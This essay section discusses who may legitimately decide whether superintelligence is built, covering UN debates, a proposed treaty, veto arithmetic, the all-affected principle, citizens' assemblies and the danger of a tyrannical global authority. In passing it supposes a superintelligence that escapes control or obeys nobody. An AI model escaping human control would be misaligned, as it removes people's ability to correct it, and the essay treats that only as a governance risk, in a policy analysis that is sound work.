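Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) describes how world leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly during the week of 21 September 2026. On Monday, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. On Wednesday, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Hugging Face's Clément Delangue asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

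The 22 signatories are about a ninth of the UN's members. They could set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, but they couldn't stop the United States or China from building it. Governments that commit to human control could also disagree about superintelligence, with some arguing that the commitment rules it out and others that they should build it once they know how to control it.

President Trump had already rejected shared decisions. Roll Call reported that in his speech on Tuesday he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. He said the United States was well ahead of China and would stay ahead. China's president, Xi Jinping, was making a state visit to Washington that week, and several American politicians urged the two men to agree on limits.

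Under the proposed treaty, Trump's opposition alone would be enough to prevent a ban. A General Assembly vote couldn't replace American consent, because the Assembly can't compel a member to regulate its companies. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but the United States and China can each veto them.

### Whether governments already have a duty to act

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that governments must regulate AI even without a new treaty. It derives a duty to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by combining the precautionary principle, which it regards as a general principle of international law, with the right to life, which requires governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

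The first step is more disputed. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops, but declined to decide whether precaution was a general principle of international law. The right to life is firmly established, but a government owes it mainly to people in its own territory or under its control. A Kenyan who feared an American superintelligence would struggle to find a court to hear her case against the United States.

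Even if the duty exists, it doesn't settle whether a government should permit superintelligence. Druzin and colleagues argue for an obligation to regulate, which a government might meet through licensing, testing or a ban. Their argument is a stronger challenge to a government that does nothing. Part of the burden of proof would shift to that government, which would have to explain why its inaction was a reasonable way to protect life.

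### National permission or a global veto

One argument against letting a single country decide is that people in every other country would also bear the risk. If the United States permits a superintelligence that escapes control, a country with 4% of the world's people will have taken that risk on behalf of the other 96%. Britain's government acknowledges that AI risks "do not respect national borders", but it opposes a national ban.

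A national ban has the opposite weakness, because the work can continue abroad. Sobel's bill would apply to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but Google could move the research to California. An American ban would matter far more, since the leading developers are in the United States, but it could still do harm if less careful developers elsewhere took the lead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the leading country has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival would have a 20% chance. A pause cuts the leader's risk to 8%, but might let the rival finish first. If *q* is the chance of being overtaken, the pause reduces the overall risk only when

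8(1 − *q*) + 20*q* < 10,

which means that *q* must be below one in six. If the two countries were equally careful, the pause would be much easier to justify. Casar has acknowledged that some people oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replies that no other industry gets to set its own safety rules according to how much risk it will tolerate.

A global rule would solve the problem of relocation but could mean losing large benefits. As with gene drives, giving every government a veto would block most good proposals, even if each government judged them correctly 99% of the time. If only two equally reliable governments had vetoes, they would approve about 98% of good proposals. The treaty's narrow membership therefore makes it much less likely that a good proposal is blocked, but it leaves most of the world without a vote. Requiring a supermajority of governments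 would be a compromise, but neither the United States nor China has much reason to accept being outvoted.

Global restraint also rewards secret violations, because a developer that continues while most others stop gains a larger lead. The developers most willing to cheat may also be the least careful. Inspections reduce this danger by making a secret project slower and easier to find. Critics can fairly reply that the treaty must work for decades and that a single successful violation would be enough to defeat it. Supporters can answer that open competition already encourages every developer to hurry, so even an imperfect treaty could make a catastrophe less likely.

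Both sides also fear concentrated power. A council of two governments that controlled the world's AI chips could use them to dominate everyone else. Proposals for a stronger world authority raise a similar fear. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That reply is strongest if a superintelligence would obey its owners. If it would obey nobody, building one would give nobody lasting power, and the main reason for a treaty would be to prevent extinction.

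## Whose consent could make a global risk legitimate

A treaty run by the United States and China would leave most of the world without a vote on superintelligence. Whether that is wrong depends on what entitles people to a vote.

### Everyone affected, or everyone bound by the law

The philosopher Robert Goodin gave an influential defence of the all-affected principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He noticed that the simplest version, which gives a vote to everyone a decision affects, is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who the voters are. If Americans voted against cooling the planet, the vote might change nothing in Mali, so Malians would have had no claim to take part, even though the opposite result might have changed their rainfall. Goodin therefore included everyone who would probably be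 affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. He acknowledged in *Democratically Binding* (2011) that this ideally gives everyone on Earth a vote on everything.

Including too many voters can change the result, though he thought it harmless because people with no interest in a question would vote at random. If a million affected people split 51 to 49 and eight billion unaffected people each voted by tossing a coin, the unaffected voters would reverse the result about 41% of the time. But a global catastrophe could kill anyone, so even a narrow version of the principle gives everyone a say.

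People affected by a decision could have a say in it without having an equal vote. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses giving people influence in proportion to their stakes, or merely requiring decision-makers to consider the effects on them. It also recounts that the political scientist Robert Dahl thought the principle was probably the best available but worried about where it led. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections. Weighting influence by stakes requires someone to measure the stakes, which is hard when nobody knows how large the harm or the benefit would be.

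On the rival view, only people bound by a law need a vote on it, because the law restricts their freedom. An American law that permitted superintelligence would regulate developers in the United States and nobody in Kenya, so Kenyans would need no vote. Valentini's *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?* describes the usual counterexample, a government that allows nuclear power stations close to its border. The people on the other side are under no new legal duty, but the decision could affect their lives far more than a law about seat belts would. *Enfranchising all subjected* (Goodin and Arrhenius, 2024) finds serious difficulties in even the best version of the rival view and suggests treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

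Another answer is to limit what voters may do instead of adding more voters. According to *Defining the demos*, a group may govern itself without giving outsiders a vote, provided it doesn't harm them. This would avoid a world election, but it leaves open whether exposing outsiders to a small risk counts as harming them. If it does, the rule forbids almost every large project near a border, and if it doesn't, a country may risk everyone's lives as long as no catastrophe occurs.

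### A vote without a world public

The political scientist Robert Keohane objected that there is no "global public", because the world's people lack a sense of common destiny and aren't used to discussing public questions together. Valentini replies that this settles only whether those people could run a democracy, not who ought to have a vote. She thinks global democracy is desirable whether votes belong to everyone affected or only to those bound by the law, since border controls, for example, restrict everyone's movement.

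But she accepts that global democracy wouldn't work today, because voters must trust one another enough to accept defeat, and she doubts that they would. In her example, a world climate body votes that the United States must take in millions of people from Bangladesh and the Maldives, and the United States refuses. She still thinks global democracy is worth pursuing, because nobody has shown it to be impossible. India and Canada have stayed democratic despite deep differences among their people, though a global democracy would be much larger.

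Her conclusion is less helpful for a permission decision, because the technology may arrive decades before the trust develops. But a vote on one technology requires less agreement than a world parliament would. People who disagree about religion and taxes mostly agree that they don't want to die, though they would still disagree about how large the risk is and how much the benefits are worth.

### What consent to a risk could mean

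Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the other eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

In medicine, a patient can refuse a treatment. If everyone could refuse a global risk in the same way, almost no such risk would be allowed. If each of eight billion people had a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that they would all agree would be about one in 3,000. Häggström reports that the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson nevertheless thought it wrong to call any weaker arrangement "informed consent", because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

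Hansson proposed a different test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each gains from being allowed to drive. Each person exposed must benefit from the system, so it isn't enough for society's total benefit to exceed the total risk.

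Hansson's test is hard to apply to a global catastrophe. Most countries can't impose a comparable risk on the United States in return, although a developer could partly make up for that by sharing the benefits. The test also requires some idea of whether the system works to each person's advantage, which people dispute under deep uncertainty. Drivers' risks and benefits balance out over many journeys, but extinction would leave no later exchanges to make up for the loss. It is therefore easier to show with this test that a gamble is unfair than that it is fair.

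Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto is unworkable, but he doesn't think this entitles AI companies to proceed without asking. He wants democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. No such election has taken place. His paper, dated 6 August 2025, discusses GPT-5, which OpenAI released the next day.

Elections are a weak form of consent to a global risk. An American election would include only about 4% of the people in danger, and they would be voting on taxes, wages and war as well as AI. Voters would also have to agree to a total amount of risk rather than judge each new model separately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. But if voters accepted a 2% risk for each new model, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release.

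### People not yet born

Future people have perhaps the most to lose from extinction, but they can't vote. Parents can speak for their children, but Goodin argues that this representation fades over time. If everyone has two children, a person will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation, about 300 years later. (Goodin gave the number as 256.) Nobody can be expected to feel a special responsibility for each of them.

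He therefore preferred to protect future people through legal duties, perhaps with a commissioner to complain when governments neglect them. In his view, a majority that ignored those duties would be acting undemocratically even if it followed every procedure. But a majority can still ignore them. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 but appointed no successor when the first one's term ended in 2006.

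Such a commissioner would also need to know what future people would want. Permitting a technology might prevent them from ever living, while refusing it might leave them with diseases it could have cured. Extinction wrongs no future person if only people who will exist count, because there won't be any. If everyone who might exist counts, they outnumber the living so heavily that the interests of the living hardly matter. Bostrom's two calculations about superintelligence lead to such different conclusions largely because they differ on which people count.

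A more modest rule would protect future people's ability to choose. Goodin holds that one generation of voters must not bind the next. That favours delay over an irreversible release, because later voters can end a delay. But it does not help people who die during the delay.

### Counting states and counting people

The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote, so 97 votes make a majority. By recent UN estimates, the 97 least populous members have about 280 million people, so governments representing 3.4% of the world's population could approve a technology on behalf of everyone. Requiring two-thirds of the members, as the Assembly does for important questions, raises that minimum share to only about 9%.

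If votes depended on population instead, the governments of India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil could outvote the other 186, because those seven countries have just over half of the world's people. A higher threshold, such as Weitzman's three-quarters, would require more governments to agree. A double majority of countries and people, like the one Switzerland requires for constitutional changes, would too, but it would still allow the seven largest countries and the 90 smallest to overrule the 96 in between.

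Countries rarely divide by size, so these coalitions are unlikely. A more serious problem is that both systems treat a government's vote as its people's consent, even when nobody elected the government. One proposed remedy is a second UN chamber with elected members and seats based on population. Goodin (2010) notes in *Global democracy* that critics dismiss this as wildly unrealistic, but he points out that wide voting rights also came late to countries that are now democratic. If the world follows the same path, governments may have to explain their decisions to foreigners long before foreigners get a vote.

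### A hundred people chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly would consult people directly without a world election. In a 2020 article in *Science*, the political theorist John Dryzek and his colleagues proposed one on genome editing. At least 100 lay people from around the world would hear evidence, deliberate and help to shape global rules. Countries regulate genome editing differently, so a scientist stopped in one country can move to another.

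In 2022, after four days, 17 of the 21 members of a British citizens' jury agreed that the government should consider changing the law to allow the editing of embryos to prevent serious genetic conditions. The organisers had chosen only people with personal or family experience of genetic conditions, so the result doesn't show what the British public would have decided. The members of the global assemblies on climate and food were closer to a cross-section of humanity, but governments could ignore their recommendations.

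Chance matters more if an assembly's vote is binding. If 60% of the world would support a technology after careful deliberation, a random assembly of 100 people would lack a majority for it only about 3% of the time. If 52% would support it, that rises to about 38%, or about 11% with an assembly of 1,000. Small peoples would usually have no member in an assembly of either size. A people as small as the Sámi would get a seat in about one in 1,000 assemblies of 100 members.

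An assembly is therefore more reliable when opinion is lopsided or when permission requires a large majority. It also works better with a narrow question, like the one given to the Cambridge review board. Even then, someone has to choose the question and the experts, and a binding assembly would give companies and governments a strong reason to influence both.

### A consensus that is not a majority

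The organisers of the 2015 summit on human gene editing wrote that it would be irresponsible to make genetic changes that children would inherit until the safety questions had been resolved and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. That standard requires more than a successful vote. In *Altered Inheritance* (2019), the bioethicist Françoise Baylis, one of the organisers, describes consensus as a way of making decisions together, in which people keep working on objections until they reach a result that everyone can live with.

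This differs from majority rule because 51% of voters can't end the discussion and ignore the other 49%. It also differs from unanimity because people can accept a decision they would not have chosen. A treaty body's consensus rule is cruder because it depends only on whether a member formally objects, not on whether anyone has tried to meet the objection.

Baylis's approach suits decisions about what kind of future people want, which a vote can settle without persuading anyone. Its weakness is that someone must declare that a consensus exists. In a 2019 *Nature* article, Baylis and 17 others called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing and left each country's authorities to judge whether their society had reached a consensus. That may be reasonable for edited embryos, because the physical risks fall mainly on the children and their descendants, but it would not be enough for a technology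 that could kill people everywhere.

Waiting for a consensus also does not restrain someone who refuses to wait. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sent him to prison only afterward.

### The case for deciding at home

Voters can remove a national government that takes a foolish risk, and its successor can change the law. *The Tower of Babel Revisited* (Lerner, 2018) argues that global bodies lack such clear accountability, because nobody can say exactly whose votes count or whether officials have followed the majority's wishes. Countries can also try different policies and learn from one another. Switzerland, for example, could watch other countries grow genetically modified crops for 20 years without growing any itself.

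Lerner adds that separate groups are less likely to share a mistake. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. This variety helps when one success is enough, as with a vaccine. But when each country can permit a technology alone, the same calculation applies to the chance that at least one permits it by mistake, which is enough to do harm. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse.

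The atomic bomb is also a poor example of the accountability Lerner praises. He credits the Manhattan Project's success to scientists working under politically accountable leaders, but voters and nearly all members of Congress knew nothing about the project. His example of NASA's search for dangerous asteroids is better, because Congress openly pays for it and no other country is worse off when it succeeds.

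The power to reverse a decision protects people mostly when a technology has been wrongly refused. Cambridge could lift its halt on experiments after seven months, but voters cannot bring back an extinct species or recall a microbe that has spread around the world.

National voters may also accept risks that others wouldn't. Suppose a technology offers the world a benefit of 20 and threatens a loss of 100, so the break-even risk is 17%. The country developing it has 4% of the world's people but would get half of the benefit. If its voters counted only their own gains and losses, they would accept a risk of up to 71%, while everyone else would accept no more than about 9%. Even if the voters were well informed and their elections were fair, most of the people they endangered would have good reason to refuse.

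### Experts, voters and survival

Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that ordinary people should also help judge which risks are worth taking. They object that much research on existential risk reflects the values of a small, powerful group. Under the most popular definitions of existential catastrophe, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology counts as one, even if people live well for a billion years without it. A permanent ban on superintelligence might then count as a disaster comparable to extinction. Cremer and Kemp think few people would agree, and want citizens' assemblies to review policies on existential risks before governments adopt them.

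Cremer and Kemp expect diverse groups to make better judgements and to reject extreme gambles. Some theoretical work supports the first claim, but diversity gives little protection when everyone relies on the same misleading report. The second claim is more convincing, as a reason to expect fewer dangerous technologies to be wrongly permitted. But the same caution could lead groups to wrongly reject useful technologies too, and Cremer and Kemp note complaints that the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

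The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of a just society without knowing their own place in it, and thought that they would insist on an equal right to vote. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also care a great deal about preventing extinction, and that democracy may not be the best way to do so. Voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn more, since one vote rarely matters. Politicians seeking re-election favour benefits that voters will notice soon. Porter and Gibbons would therefore leave room to experiment with some undemocratic systems.

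Porter and Gibbons treat democracy's faults only as a reason against requiring democracy, which other reasons might outweigh, and don't claim to know which system would be safest. The weakest step in their argument is from democracy's faults to the alternatives, because unelected rulers can also be ignorant or short-sighted, and their subjects have fewer ways to correct them. An experiment with such rulers might be impossible to end, and Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe. Voters' ignorance also doesn't explain the current race to build superintelligence. Polls in the United States and Britain show majorities in favour of restraint, but companies continue and governments let them.

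### The danger of an authority that can say no

A world body with the power to forbid a technology might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also abuse that power. Lerner counts a tyrannical global authority as a possible catastrophic risk. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government might last much longer than earlier totalitarian regimes, because it would have no rivals to fight it and no freer countries to inspire its subjects.

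Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers. Fear of a sudden nuclear attack helped give American presidents sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. In 2019 Bostrom imagined a future in which almost anyone could destroy a city, and everyone wore a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones so that the police could stop an attack in time. Cremer and Kemp doubt that such surveillance would work, and point out that powerful states and companies create most of these dangers.

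Whether controlling a technology requires controlling everyone, as the strongest of these warnings assume, depends on how many people could build it. Making mirror bacteria might take a well-equipped laboratory and half a billion dollars, so inspectors could watch a few sites and suppliers and leave everyone else alone. A weapon that people could make at home would require something much closer to Bostrom's tags. Superintelligence could shift from the first case to the second if better methods eventually let people train it on ordinary computers.

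Lerner also expects a global body to be too large and unaccountable to act decisively, which makes it harder to see how the same body would become a tyrant. But both dangers could be real, because a weak organisation might gain power during a crisis. Governments could limit the body to one technology, give it no forces of its own and let members leave. But a government that wanted to build the technology could then leave to escape the ban.
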